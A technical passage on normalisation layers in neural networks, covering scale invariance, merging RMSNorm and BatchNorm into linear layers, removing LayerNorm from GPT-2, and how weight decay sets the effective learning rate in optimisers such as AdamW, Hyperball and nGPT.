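With a residual connection, the normalisation layer may divide only one of the two terms. If the layer is inside the block and the block is 1-homogeneous, the sum $h+F(h)$ becomes $h+F(h)/r(h)$. For example, let $h=(6,2)$ and $F(h)=(0,h_1)$. The sum is $(6,8)$ without RMSNorm and $(6,\,3.34)$ with it, so the larger coordinate changes from the second to the first.

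RMSNorm divides tokens by different numbers before attention mixes them. Suppose attention adds the token vectors $(10,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with weights 0.4 and 0.6. The result is $(4,\,0.6)$. Applying RMSNorm to each token first gives $(0.57,\,0.85)$, which is not a multiple of the original result. This example keeps the attention weights fixed, but in a real transformer they come from a softmax over scores computed from the tokens, so normalising the tokens would change the weights as well.

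Inserting RMSNorm into an existing transformer can therefore change its predictions, even though it cannot change those of a bias-free ReLU classifier.

### The effect of ε

The constant $\varepsilon$ does not affect the insertion proof, but it does break scale invariance. If the mean square of $h$ is $q$, the output of RMSNorm is the exact value (the one with $\varepsilon=0$) multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{q+\varepsilon}} .$$

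With $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, this factor is 0.999995 at $q=1$ and 0.995 at $q=0.001$. It matters when $q$ is comparable to $\varepsilon$. For example, the vector $(0.004,\,0.003)$ has a mean square of $1.25\times10^{-5}$, so its output is 0.745 times the exact value. Doubling the vector raises the factor to 0.913, whereas a scale-invariant layer would give the same output for both vectors.

When the mean square of $h$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon$, RMSNorm approximately multiplies $h$ by $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, so the layer behaves like a 1-homogeneous function near the origin and like a 0-homogeneous one far from it. Multiplying $\varepsilon$ by $a^2$ whenever $h$ is multiplied by $a$ restores exact invariance, just as scaling the biases with the input restores homogeneity in a ReLU network.

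### Tracking degrees through a network

In a network with many layers, it is not obvious whether multiplying all the weights by one factor leaves the output unchanged. Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, give an algorithm for checking. It draws the network as a graph of modules and visits them in an order in which each module comes after the modules that feed it. At each step it records the degree of the module's output in the trained weights, using these rules:

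| Module | Degree of its input | Degree of its output |
|---|---|---|
| Network input | – | 0 |
| Linear layer or convolution | $k$ | $k+1$ |
| Adding a trained bias | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of two branches | $k$ and $k$ | $k$ |
| Normalisation without gain or shift | $k$ | 0 |
| Normalisation with trained gain and shift | $k$ | 1 |
| ReLU or pooling | $k$ | $k$ |

If the degrees at a module do not fit its rule, the algorithm stops and returns "false". If it reaches the output and finds degree 0 there, the network is scale-invariant in its weights.

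Consider a network with two linear layers, each followed by normalisation without a gain or shift, and a ReLU between them. The degree of homogeneity starts at 0, rises to 1 after the first linear layer and returns to 0 after normalisation. The second linear layer and its normalisation repeat this pattern. An output matrix would then raise the degree to 1. Li and Arora avoid this by fixing the output matrix at its random initial values, so it does not count as a trained weight. Fixing it this way had been harmless in earlier experiments.

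Suppose the first normalisation layer has a trained gain and shift, and the second linear layer has a trained bias. The signal has degree 1 after normalisation and degree 2 after the linear layer, but the bias has degree 1. Scaling all the weights therefore changes the ratio between the signal and the bias, so the algorithm returns "false".

The algorithm can return "false" for a network that has the property. For example, if BatchNorm comes directly after a bias, it subtracts the bias along with the mean, so the bias has no effect during training and one can delete it before running the algorithm. LayerNorm subtracts only the average over neurons, so a bias that differs between neurons can break the invariance.

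A residual connection requires both branches to have the same degree. *Robust Training of Neural Networks Using Scale Invariant Architectures* (2022) presents a version of the language model BERT in which every encoder layer maps an input of degree 2 to an output of degree 2. Its feed-forward block normalises the input, which gives degree 0, and then applies two linear layers, which raise the degree to 2. The model uses ReLU instead of GELU, and it replaces the softmax in attention with a ReLU followed by normalisation because softmax is not homogeneous.

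### A rescaling that leaves a pre-norm transformer unchanged

Standard transformers fail Li and Arora's test because scaling all their weights changes the attention scores inside the softmax. An exact symmetry remains if only some of the weights are scaled.

The residual stream is the vector that a transformer keeps for each token and that each block adds to. In a pre-norm transformer, each block normalises the stream before reading it:

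$$h_{l+1}=h_l+F_l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\big),\qquad \text{logits}=W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\text{last}}),$$

where the logits are the scores that go into the final softmax. McLean and colleagues describe this placement as typical of frontier models.

Suppose we multiply the embeddings (the vectors that start the stream) by $a>0$, along with the last weight matrix of every block and its bias, if it has one. The starting vector $h_0$ becomes $ah_0$. If $h_l$ has become $ah_l$, normalisation removes the factor, so the block computes the same values as before up to its last matrix. The scaled matrix and bias then multiply the block's output by $a$, and the sum is $ah_l+aF_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))=ah_{l+1}$. By induction, every vector in the stream is multiplied by $a$. The final normalisation removes this factor before the output matrix, so the logits do not change.

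The argument holds for any computation inside a block, including softmax attention, GELU, SwiGLU and biases, and for both RMSNorm and LayerNorm. With a nonzero $\varepsilon$, it is exact only if one multiplies the $\varepsilon$ of every normalisation layer that reads the stream by $a^2$. It also requires the output matrix to be separate from the embeddings. Some models, including GPT-2, use one matrix for both, and scaling that matrix would scale the logits too.

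The length of the residual stream is therefore meaningless by itself. Two transformers can compute the same function with streams of very different lengths, just as two ReLU networks can with different weight norms. A block's effect depends on the length of its contribution relative to that of the stream it joins.

### Merging a normalisation layer into its neighbours

At inference, BatchNorm can disappear completely. Suppose it follows a linear layer $Wx+b$, and let $S$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $g_i/\sqrt{v_i+\varepsilon}$. Then

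$$\mathrm{BatchNorm}(Wx+b)=SWx+\big(S(b-m)+\beta\big),$$

which is a linear layer with new weights and a new bias. For example, take a neuron that computes $2x_1$, with $m=1$, $\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}=2$, $g=3$ and $\beta=0.5$. The merged neuron computes $3x_1-1$, and both versions give 8 at $x_1=3$. The merged layer usually has a nonzero bias, so a network that contains BatchNorm is generally not 1-homogeneous in its input at inference, even if its linear layers have no biases.

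Neighbouring linear layers can absorb only part of LayerNorm or RMSNorm. The next weight matrix can absorb the gains, because $W(g\odot z)$ equals $W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,z$. LayerNorm's shift $\beta$ becomes an extra bias $W\beta$ in that layer. The preceding linear layer can absorb the centring if one shifts each column of its matrix, and its bias vector, to have mean zero. In a pre-norm transformer, one has to do this for the embeddings and for every matrix that writes to the residual stream. One can then replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm without retraining or changing the outputs.

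The division by $r(h)$ remains, because no fixed matrix can reproduce it. However, it can move. Graef, Makraduli and colleagues (2024), in *FlashNorm*, use the fact that a scalar passes through a matrix multiplication. A processor can compute $Wh$ and $r(h)$ at the same time and divide afterwards. If a bias-free ReLU block follows, the division can wait until the end of the block:

$$V\,\sigma\!\left(W\frac{h}{r(h)}\right)=\frac{1}{r(h)}\,V\,\sigma(Wh).$$

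This is the insertion proof used for a different purpose. That proof compares a network with RMSNorm to one without it, whereas here the division still takes place and the outputs are equal.

The block's degree determines how far we can move the division by $r(h)$ and which power of $r(h)$ we divide by. A ReLU-gated block has degree 2, so we divide its output by $r(h)^2$. SwiGLU has no degree, but it is linear in one of its two branches. We can divide at the end for that branch, but must divide before the activation for the other. If the linear layer has a bias, we must divide before adding it.

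Some models apply a second RMSNorm to the queries and keys inside attention. If there is no bias between the two RMSNorms, the division in the first does not change the normalised queries and keys, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$, and Graef and colleagues point out that one can skip it for them. The value vectors have no second normalisation, so they still need the first.

Graef and colleagues tested merging the gains on three language models. On SmolLM2-135M, the original and merged models gave identical logits. On Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, here per word) changed from 8.0668 to 8.0672, which is consistent with rounding error. A tiny rounding difference can still occasionally change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, and the rest of the generated text then differs. McLean and colleagues warn that postponing the division can also make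 the sums inside a matrix multiplication less accurate, because the activations being multiplied are unnormalised.

The gain in speed depends on the workload. On an NVIDIA T4, normalisation and the multiplication after it together took 33–35% less time for batches of at least 4,096 tokens at the size of SmolLM2-135M, and 12–14% less for batches of at least 1,024 tokens at the size of Llama-7B. There was no gain on the T4 for batches of 64 tokens or fewer. In a test on another small model, deleting RMSNorm entirely raised the speed only from 204 to 225 tokens per second, so rewriting the layer could not have made that model more than about 10% faster.

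### Representing the same functions with and without normalisation

A network with normalisation might be able to imitate one without it by using different weights. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026) study this for networks with one hidden layer in *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization*. Their target network has $N$ hidden neurons and no normalisation. The approximating network has RMSNorm or LayerNorm directly before or after the activation, and they ask how many neurons it needs to approximate the target to any accuracy on a bounded region.

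For ReLU networks the answer is $N+1$ with RMSNorm and $N+2$ with LayerNorm. The construction for RMSNorm gives the extra neuron a large constant value $M$, which dominates the root mean square and makes it nearly the same for every input. With $\varepsilon=0$, normalising the extended vector $(h,M)$ and multiplying by the constant $M/\sqrt{N+1}$ turns the original $N$ coordinates into

$$\frac{h}{\sqrt{1+\lVert h\rVert^2/M^2}} .$$

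As $M$ grows, the normalised values of the original neurons, multiplied by $M/\sqrt{N+1}$, approach $h$. For the hidden vector $(6,2)$, the factor multiplying $h$ is 0.845 at $M=10$, 0.998 at $M=100$ and 0.99998 at $M=1000$. The output weights include the multiplication by $M/\sqrt{N+1}$ and are zero for the extra neuron. LayerNorm needs a second extra neuron to compensate for the centring.

Homogeneity matters when normalisation comes before the activation and has no gains. The activation then receives $h$ multiplied by a small constant. If the activation is 1-homogeneous, its output is multiplied by the same constant, which the output weights can undo. Without homogeneity, one extra neuron may not be enough. For example, the root mean square of $d$ numbers is at least $1/\sqrt d$ times the largest of them, so no coordinate of an RMSNorm output exceeds $\sqrt d$. With the activation $\max(0,\,t-\sqrt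 d)$, every hidden neuron then outputs zero and the network is constant. Trained gains solve this by enlarging the coordinates before the activation.

Ni and colleagues also prove that the extra neuron is necessary in the worst case. Suppose a map $W_2\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$ with only $N$ hidden coordinates approximates the identity on the unit ball in $N$ dimensions. If $W_1$ is invertible, there is one point $p$ where $W_1p+b_1=0$, and the map is constant along every ray that starts at $p$. The ray from $p$ through the centre of the ball covers a length of at least 1 inside the ball. Over that length the identity changes by at least 1 while the map stays constant, so the error reaches at least $\tfrac12$. If $W_1$ is not invertible, the map is constant along a whole diameter, so the error reaches at least 1.

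These results concern what a network can represent, but training may not find the required weights. Ni and colleagues set the weights in their experiments by formula instead of training them, and the errors fell at the predicted rates. The theory assumes $\varepsilon=0$ and a single normalisation layer, and does not cover residual connections or deep networks. The construction also needs large output weights, which grow in proportion to $M$.

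In the other direction, a ReLU network with biases but no normalisation can approximate RMSNorm on any bounded region that stays away from the origin, because RMSNorm is continuous there. It cannot match RMSNorm exactly, because RMSNorm is curved and a ReLU network is piecewise linear. If $\varepsilon=0$, even approximation fails near the origin, because RMSNorm is discontinuous there. For example, it maps $(0.001,0)$ and $(-0.001,0)$ to $(1.41,0)$ and $(-1.41,0)$, and scaling the two points towards the origin leaves their outputs unchanged. Bias-free ReLU networks approximate RMSNorm poorly even far from the origin, because they have degree 1 and RMSNorm has degree 0.

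### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

The identities so far hold for any weights and need no training. Deleting normalisation from a trained transformer, by contrast, changes the function it computes, so the model needs further training to compensate.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. This turns the LayerNorm into an affine map, which can be merged into the neighbouring layers. Replacing every LayerNorm at once damaged the models beyond repair, so the team replaced the layers one at a time and fine-tuned after each replacement. They also penalised differences in the residual stream's standard deviation between tokens, which makes a fixed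 divisor a better substitute.

Fine-tuning can lower the loss by itself, so they also fine-tuned control models, which kept LayerNorm, for the same number of steps. The table gives the average loss per token on held-out text from OpenWebText, the dataset they used for fine-tuning.

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | With LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 3.0126 | 3.0797 | 0.0671 |
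| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.7390 | 2.7642 | 0.0252 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.6240 | 2.6384 | 0.0144 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.4799 | 2.5052 | 0.0253 |

A difference of 0.0671 corresponds to a perplexity about 7% higher, and 0.0144 to one about 1.5% higher. Longer fine-tuning did not eliminate these differences, which Baroni and colleagues interpret as a small, lasting benefit from LayerNorm.

The largest model, GPT-2 XL, also failed badly without LayerNorm on The Pile, a more varied dataset. Its average loss was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original model. The median losses were close, at 1.09 and 1.01, so a very small number of sequences caused the difference. When Baroni and colleagues removed sequences containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the average fell to 2.40, only 0.025 above the original model's average on the same sequences. They suggest that the model is highly overconfident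 on a few of the sequences they removed. This is possible because LayerNorm would bring an unusually long vector back to normal length, whereas a fixed divisor leaves it long and the logits grow with it.

Removing LayerNorm makes the network easier to analyse. Researchers often treat the final LayerNorm's divisor as a constant when they estimate how much an attention head contributes directly to a logit. In the original GPT-2 Small, the average error of this estimate was 49% of the average size of the true effect. In the model without LayerNorm, the divisor is constant, so the error was zero.

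Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, removed normalisation during the original training instead. They trained transformers with 1 to 30 million parameters on simple stories, and gradually replaced RMSNorm with a fixed scaling in all the blocks at the same time. With the final RMSNorm still in place, the validation loss was 0.7–1.5% higher than in ordinary models. Merging the fixed scalings into the weights made text generation up to 1.18 times as fast.

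The final normalisation layer was harder to remove. While it is there, lengthening the last hidden vector does not change the logits, so training cannot reduce the loss that way. Without it, the logits grew rapidly during training. A penalty that kept the vector near a fixed length largely prevented this and brought the loss to within 0.8–1.8% of the ordinary models' loss. Kanavalau and colleagues excluded one run with an unusually high loss from that comparison.

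## Training weights whose scale has no effect on the output

When a normalisation layer cancels the scale of the weights before it, lengthening those weights does not change the network's output. It still affects training, because a step of a given size turns a long weight vector less than a short one.

Let $w$ be a group of weights with this property, such as one neuron's weights before BatchNorm or a whole matrix before RMSNorm. With the other weights fixed, the training loss satisfies $L(cw)=L(w)$ for every $c>0$. The loss therefore has degree 0 in $w$, and Euler's identity gives

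$$w^\top\nabla L(w)=0,$$

so the gradient is perpendicular to $w$. The scaling rule for the Jacobian gives

$$\nabla L(cw)=\frac1c\,\nabla L(w),$$

so the gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\lVert w\rVert$ as $w$ gets longer.

Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves $w$ to $w-\eta\nabla L(w)$. Since the step is at right angles to $w$, Pythagoras's theorem gives

$$\lVert w_{t+1}\rVert^2=\lVert w_t\rVert^2+\eta^2\lVert\nabla L(w_t)\rVert^2 .$$

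Every step with a nonzero gradient therefore lengthens $w$. The growth is of order $\eta^2$, so the length stays constant in gradient flow.

To see how far the direction moves, write $\hat w=w/\lVert w\rVert$ and take out a factor of $\lVert w\rVert$:

$$w-\eta\nabla L(w)=\lVert w\rVert\left(\hat w-\frac{\eta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\nabla L(\hat w)\right).$$

Multiplying $w$ by a positive constant doesn't change the network's output, so a gradient step from $w$ with learning rate $\eta$ gives the same network as a step from the unit vector $\hat w = w/\lVert w\rVert$ with learning rate $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$. This second rate is called the effective learning rate, and for a fixed $\eta$ it falls by a factor of four when the norm of $w$ doubles.

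For example, the loss $1-w_1/\lVert w\rVert$ is lowest when $w$ points along the positive first axis. At $(0,1)$ its gradient is $(-1,0)$, and a gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta=0.1$ moves $w$ to $(0.1,1)$, turning it by 5.7°. At $(0,2)$ the gradient is $(-0.5,0)$, and a step with the same learning rate moves $w$ to $(0.05,2)$, turning it by 1.4°.

Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, so its steps do not get shorter when the gradient shrinks. Its effective learning rate is $\eta/\lVert w\rVert$, which only halves when the norm doubles. Adam also rescales each coordinate separately and averages over past gradients, so a single step need not be perpendicular to $w$ and can shorten it. The norm still tends to grow over a whole run. For example, *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) reports that the effective learning rate fell steadily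 in 64-million-parameter language models trained with Adam at a constant learning rate and no weight decay.

### Weight decay sets the size of the step

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples, so the gradient stays noisy even when the average gradient is small. Suppose its length at the unit vector, $\lVert\nabla L(\hat w)\rVert$, is roughly a constant $G$. Weight decay with coefficient $\lambda$ also multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, which gives

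$$\lVert w_{t+1}\rVert^2=(1-\eta\lambda)^2\lVert w_t\rVert^2+\frac{\eta^2G^2}{\lVert w_t\rVert^2}.$$

As $w$ gets longer, the growth from the gradient weakens and the shrinkage from decay strengthens. They balance when $2\eta\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2=\eta^2G^2/\lVert w\rVert^2$, ignoring a tiny term in $(\eta\lambda)^2$. The equilibrium norm is therefore

$$\lVert w\rVert=\left(\frac{\eta G^2}{2\lambda}\right)^{1/4}.$$

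At this length, each step turns $w$ by about $\eta G/\lVert w\rVert^2=\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$ radians, which doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, standard values for image classifiers, the turn is 0.01 radians, or 0.57°.

Quadrupling $\lambda$ doubles this angle and shortens the weights by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Here weight decay sets a step size but does not restrict the functions the network can represent, because every direction of $w$ is available at every length. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, credit this observation to a 2017 paper by van Laarhoven.

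The same calculation works for optimisers whose updates have a fixed length $U$ before being multiplied by $\eta$. The table compares the two cases without momentum (averaging past gradients).

| | SGD | Fixed-length updates, as in Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Effective learning rate | $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$ | $\eta/\lVert w\rVert$ |
| Equilibrium norm | $(\eta G^2/2\lambda)^{1/4}$ | $(\eta U^2/2\lambda)^{1/2}$ |
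| Turn per step at equilibrium | $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$ | $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$ |

Kosson and colleagues derived versions with momentum, which multiplies the angle by a factor that depends only on the momentum coefficients. They treated training as a random walk with gradients that are pure noise, and found that the predictions held well in various real networks.

Their analysis may also explain why AdamW outperforms Adam with an L2 penalty. AdamW shrinks the weights directly, so at equilibrium the weight vectors of all neurons rotate at the same rate. When the penalty is part of the loss, Adam also divides the penalty's gradient by the typical gradient size. Neurons with large gradients then decay less, so their weight vectors grow longer and rotate more slowly.

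In the SGD formula, the gap between $\lVert w\rVert^4$ and its equilibrium value shrinks roughly as $e^{-4\eta\lambda t}$, so with the values above it falls by a factor of $e$ every 5,000 steps. Until $\lVert w\rVert$ is close to equilibrium, the effective learning rate also depends on the initial norm.

The balance can also fail if $G$ does not stay constant. Near a perfect solution the gradient almost vanishes, so weight decay shrinks $w$ until the effective learning rate is large enough to push $w$ away from the solution. Li and Arora proved this for a final linear layer that learns to separate two classes with large batches. SGD reaches the minimum with either weight decay or BatchNorm alone, but with both, the error keeps returning to a level of order $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, however large the batches are. Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become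 Unstable?*, solved a normalised regression model exactly and found that its balance point is unstable. A constant learning rate with weight decay produced recurring cycles instead of a steady state. The equilibrium norm is therefore a better guide to noisy training than to training that is close to a perfect fit.

### Weight decay as a growing learning rate

If weight decay only keeps the effective learning rate from falling, then raising the learning rate should be able to replace it. Li and Arora proved that the replacement can be exact. On a scale-invariant loss, SGD with a fixed learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$ produces the same sequence of functions as SGD without decay and with the learning rate

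$$\eta_t=\eta\,(1-\eta\lambda)^{-2t-1}\qquad\text{at step }t=0,1,2,\dots$$

The proof undoes the shrinkage. Let $\rho=1-\eta\lambda$, let $w_t$ be the weights with decay, and define $\tilde w_t=\rho^{-t}w_t$, which has the same direction. Dividing the update $w_{t+1}=\rho w_t-\eta\nabla L(w_t)$ by $\rho^{t+1}$ gives

$$\tilde w_{t+1}=\tilde w_t-\eta\rho^{-t-1}\nabla L(w_t)=\tilde w_t-\eta\rho^{-2t-1}\nabla L(\tilde w_t).$$

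The last step uses the scaling rule. Since $w_t = \rho^t \tilde w_t$, the gradient at $w_t$ is $\rho^{-t}$ times the gradient at $\tilde w_t$. The rescaled weights $\tilde w_t$ therefore follow gradient descent without weight decay, at the stated learning rate.

The theorem extends to SGD with momentum, with a different growth factor. Li and Arora tested it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, using a 32-layer residual network. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9 and the values of $\eta$ and $\lambda$ above, the learning rate must grow by about 0.1% per step, or a factor of 1.481 per epoch. The learning rate reaches about $4\times10^{12}$ after 80 epochs. The network still trained much as it did under the standard recipe, because $\lVert w\rVert^2$ grew in proportion to the learning rate.

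Standard training also lowers the learning rate a few times. In the equivalent schedule, each reduction becomes a single drop followed by slower exponential growth. The equivalence requires a correction to the momentum at each drop, but omitting this correction made little difference.

Besides fixing the output matrix, Li and Arora had to freeze the gains and shifts of BatchNorm. When they trained the gains and shifts, these parameters and the weights of the next convolution grew exponentially and sometimes became too large for 32-bit arithmetic.

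### An unintended fall in reinforcement learning

Without weight decay, the effective learning rate falls even if nobody planned it. This can be useful in a training run of fixed length, but a network that has to keep learning may almost stop. In *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then drew new labels and continued, 500 times in all. With normalisation layers, the weights grew, the gradients shrank and performance on later tasks fell. Rescaling the weights to their initial norm after each task, which does not change the function the network computes, kept performance at the level of a newly initialised network.

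A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards, and its training data change as its behaviour changes. Lyle and colleagues' remedy, Normalize-and-Project, puts a normalisation layer before every activation and regularly rescales each weight matrix to its initial norm. On a sequence of Atari games, an agent trained this way did better after 400 million frames than a standard agent that started with fresh weights.

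However, the unplanned fall in the effective learning rate helped on single games. An agent can learn some parts of its value function, which estimates future reward, only when the effective learning rate is small. Lyle and colleagues suggest that this is why weight decay often harms such agents.

### Weight decay in language models

For AdamW with learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the equilibrium norm of the weights is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, and the angle they rotate per step depends on $\eta\lambda$. Doubling $\eta$ and halving $\lambda$ should therefore double the norm and leave training almost unchanged. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, compared runs with $(\eta,\lambda)=(0.002,\,0.2)$ and $(0.004,\,0.1)$. The loss curves nearly coincided, and the plotted norms of query and key matrices were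 roughly twice as large in the second run.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, tested the effective learning rate more directly. They gave several runs very different learning-rate schedules and rescaled the weight matrices at every step so that $\eta/\lVert W\rVert$ matched that of a reference run, where $\lVert W\rVert$ is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). They made 26 comparisons, using models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters and three optimisers. The average gap between the loss curves was below 0.005 in every comparison, with a median of 0.0025. In one of these settings, changing the order of the training data alone gave a gap of 0.016.

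They then removed weight decay from an AdamW run and adjusted only its learning rate to reproduce the effective learning rate of a run with $\lambda=0.1$. The loss curves differed by 0.0048 on average. This is strong evidence that weight decay affects the training loss mainly through the effective learning rate, though models with matching losses may still perform differently on other tasks.

The result also explains why a run with weight decay often has a higher loss at first than one without it, but a lower loss at the end. Weight decay keeps the effective learning rate high for longer. This speeds up progress but also adds noise, which keeps the loss higher until the learning rate falls near the end of training.

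For AdamW, the gap between $\lVert w\rVert^2$ and its equilibrium value shrinks roughly as $e^{-2\eta\lambda t}$, or by a factor of $e$ every 1,250 steps at $\eta\lambda=0.0004$ and every 12,500 steps if $\eta$ is ten times smaller. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* uses this delay to explain why the best learning rate does not follow a simple power law as training gets longer. Longer runs favour smaller learning rates, at which the weights may not reach equilibrium before training ends.

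Learning-rate schedules also change the equilibrium. When $\eta$ falls late in training, the weight norm shrinks and the gradients grow. Wen and colleagues observed this in a 1.2-billion-parameter model. According to the survey *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), Defazio proposed lowering $\lambda$ in proportion to $\eta$, which keeps the equilibrium norm constant. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found the same correction effective in larger models. It also notes that Defazio's argument does not cover Muon, whose updates have a nearly fixed size and are not perpendicular to the weights.

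The optimiser's memory can shift the equilibrium even when $\eta$ and $\lambda$ stay the same. If successive updates point in similar directions, their effects on the norm add up instead of partly cancelling. AdEMAMix adds a second, much slower average of past gradients to AdamW. *How Multi-Timescale Memory Cools Optimization* (Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova, 2026) found that this slower average accounted for only about 5% of the squared size of each update, yet the squared norm of the weights was 42 times larger than with AdamW, and the weights turned about six times more slowly. Fixing the norm improved AdamW and made AdEMAMix worse, leaving about a third of the original difference. Much of AdEMAMix's advantage therefore seems to come from the slower rotation.

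### Keeping the weights on a sphere

Instead of relying on weight decay to settle at a suitable norm, an optimiser can fix the norm and set the rotation directly. Wen and colleagues' method, Hyperball, does this for any base optimiser. It scales the optimiser's update to a matrix $\hat u_t$ of norm 1, takes a step, and rescales the result to the initial norm $R$:

$$W_{t+1}=R\,\frac{W_t-\eta R\,\hat u_t}{\lVert W_t-\eta R\,\hat u_t\rVert}.$$

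If the update is perpendicular to $W_t$, the matrix turns by about $\eta$ radians, whatever the values of $R$ and the gradient.

In models with 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would have needed 20–30% more training tokens to match Muon with Hyperball, but only about 10% more to match Muon with weight decay. Between 4 and 512 layers, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with 3 for AdamW and 4 for Muon with weight decay. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with Muon and Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 below an AdamW baseline, but this comparison does not separate the effect of Hyperball from that of Muon.

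*Puro-2B* (2026), a report on training a language model on a small budget, adopted the same combination for its attention and feed-forward matrices. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes other methods that fix the spectral norm instead. This also fixes the Lipschitz constant of each linear layer, but calculating the spectral norm exactly takes more computation.

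Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, asked whether Hyperball finds better directions or only changes the step size. They measured the actual angle between successive weights, which accounts for updates that are not perpendicular to the weights. Removing the part of the update along $W$ had little direct effect on this angle. By changing only the learning-rate schedule, they could make ordinary Muon behave largely like Hyperball, and Hyperball largely like ordinary Muon. Liu and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a closer match, an average gap of 0.0012 after the first 7,500 steps. Hyperball's advantage so far seems to be that it makes the effective learning rate easy to control, though it still needs a good schedule.

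The normalised transformer, nGPT, applies the constraint to activations as well as weights. Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, removed weight decay and all RMSNorm and LayerNorm layers. After every training step, they rescale the rows or columns of each weight matrix to length 1. Each block also moves the residual stream along a sphere:

$$h\leftarrow\mathrm{Norm}\big(h+\alpha\odot(h_{\text{block}}-h)\big),$$

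where Norm scales a vector to length 1, $h_{\text{block}}$ is the block's normalised output and $\alpha$ is a learned vector of step sizes, initially 0.05. Further learned scales restore the magnitudes that matter, such as the size of the logits.

In 2024, nGPT reached the baseline's loss in 4 to 20 times fewer steps, depending on the length of the training texts, but each step took 60–80% longer. In *Training nGPT* (2026), Loshchilov and Ginsburg tested an updated version on larger models. These models combine attention with Mamba-2, a recurrent layer, and use only some of their parameters for each token.

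| Total parameters | Training tokens | Validation loss, baseline | Validation loss, nGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 88 billion | 1.6435 | 1.5881 |
| 4 billion | 215 billion | 1.4330 | 1.3928 |
| 14 billion | 560 billion | 1.2827 | 1.2489 |
| 30 billion | 1,000 billion | 1.2113 | 1.1754 |

The largest nGPT model needed about half as many tokens as the baseline to reach the same loss, with about 6% overhead. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the sphere, because the nGPT models also used a modified optimiser and a different learning-rate schedule. In smaller models, changing how the optimiser treats very small gradients saved an estimated 15–20% of the tokens on its own. The recipe also limits how far most weight vectors can turn in one step, to at most 1° after the first tenth of training.

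Part of the original nGPT's advantage came from another change in effective learning rate. nGPT stores many of its learned scales as numbers near $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the model's width, and multiplies them by $\sqrt d$ when using them. With $d=1024$, an Adam step of 0.001 then changes a scale of 1 by 3.2% instead of 0.1%. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) removed this increase for the residual and layer scales, and nGPT then performed about as well as a simpler model with fixed weight norms.

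### Layers whose scale still matters

Few weights in a real transformer are exactly scale-invariant. The query and key matrices qualify if they have no biases and the model normalises queries and keys immediately after computing them. Doubling the last matrix of a pre-norm block changes the output, because it doubles the block's contribution relative to the residual stream. For a matrix whose input comes from a normalisation layer, Wen and colleagues argue that fixing the matrix's norm need not limit what the network can represent, because the layer's gain can supply the missing scale. This argument requires a trainable gain. Hyperball does not fix the norms of gains and embeddings, because their size carries information.

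Liu and colleagues found that removing the normalisation of queries and keys increased the average gap between matched loss curves from 0.0023 to 0.0052. Freezing the RMSNorm gains as well raised it to 0.0184, even though this makes the network more scale-invariant, so exact scale invariance cannot be what makes the curves match. They leave the cause open, but one possible explanation is that trainable gains adjust to offset the imposed changes in the matrix norms. This would fit with the gap growing from 0.0028 to 0.0075 when the learning rate and the norms oscillated 32 times during training instead of twice, which left the gains less time to adjust.

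Biases and gains also have their own step size. Kosson and colleagues point out that Adam moves a bias by an amount proportional to $\eta$, while weights at equilibrium turn by an angle proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. Doubling $\eta$ and halving $\lambda$ therefore leaves the rotation of the weights unchanged but doubles the size of the bias updates. This change hardly affected the loss in Wen and colleagues' pair of runs.

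The output matrix usually has no normalisation after it, so its scale determines how confident the predictions are. In nGPT, a separate learned vector of scales controls this confidence. Loshchilov and Ginsburg found that the average of these scales grew logarithmically while an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens. This average multiplies the gradient that reaches every earlier layer, and no learning-rate schedule includes that factor. They now divide the gradient by this average without changing the predictions, and preliminary experiments showed no loss of performance.

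## Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a network

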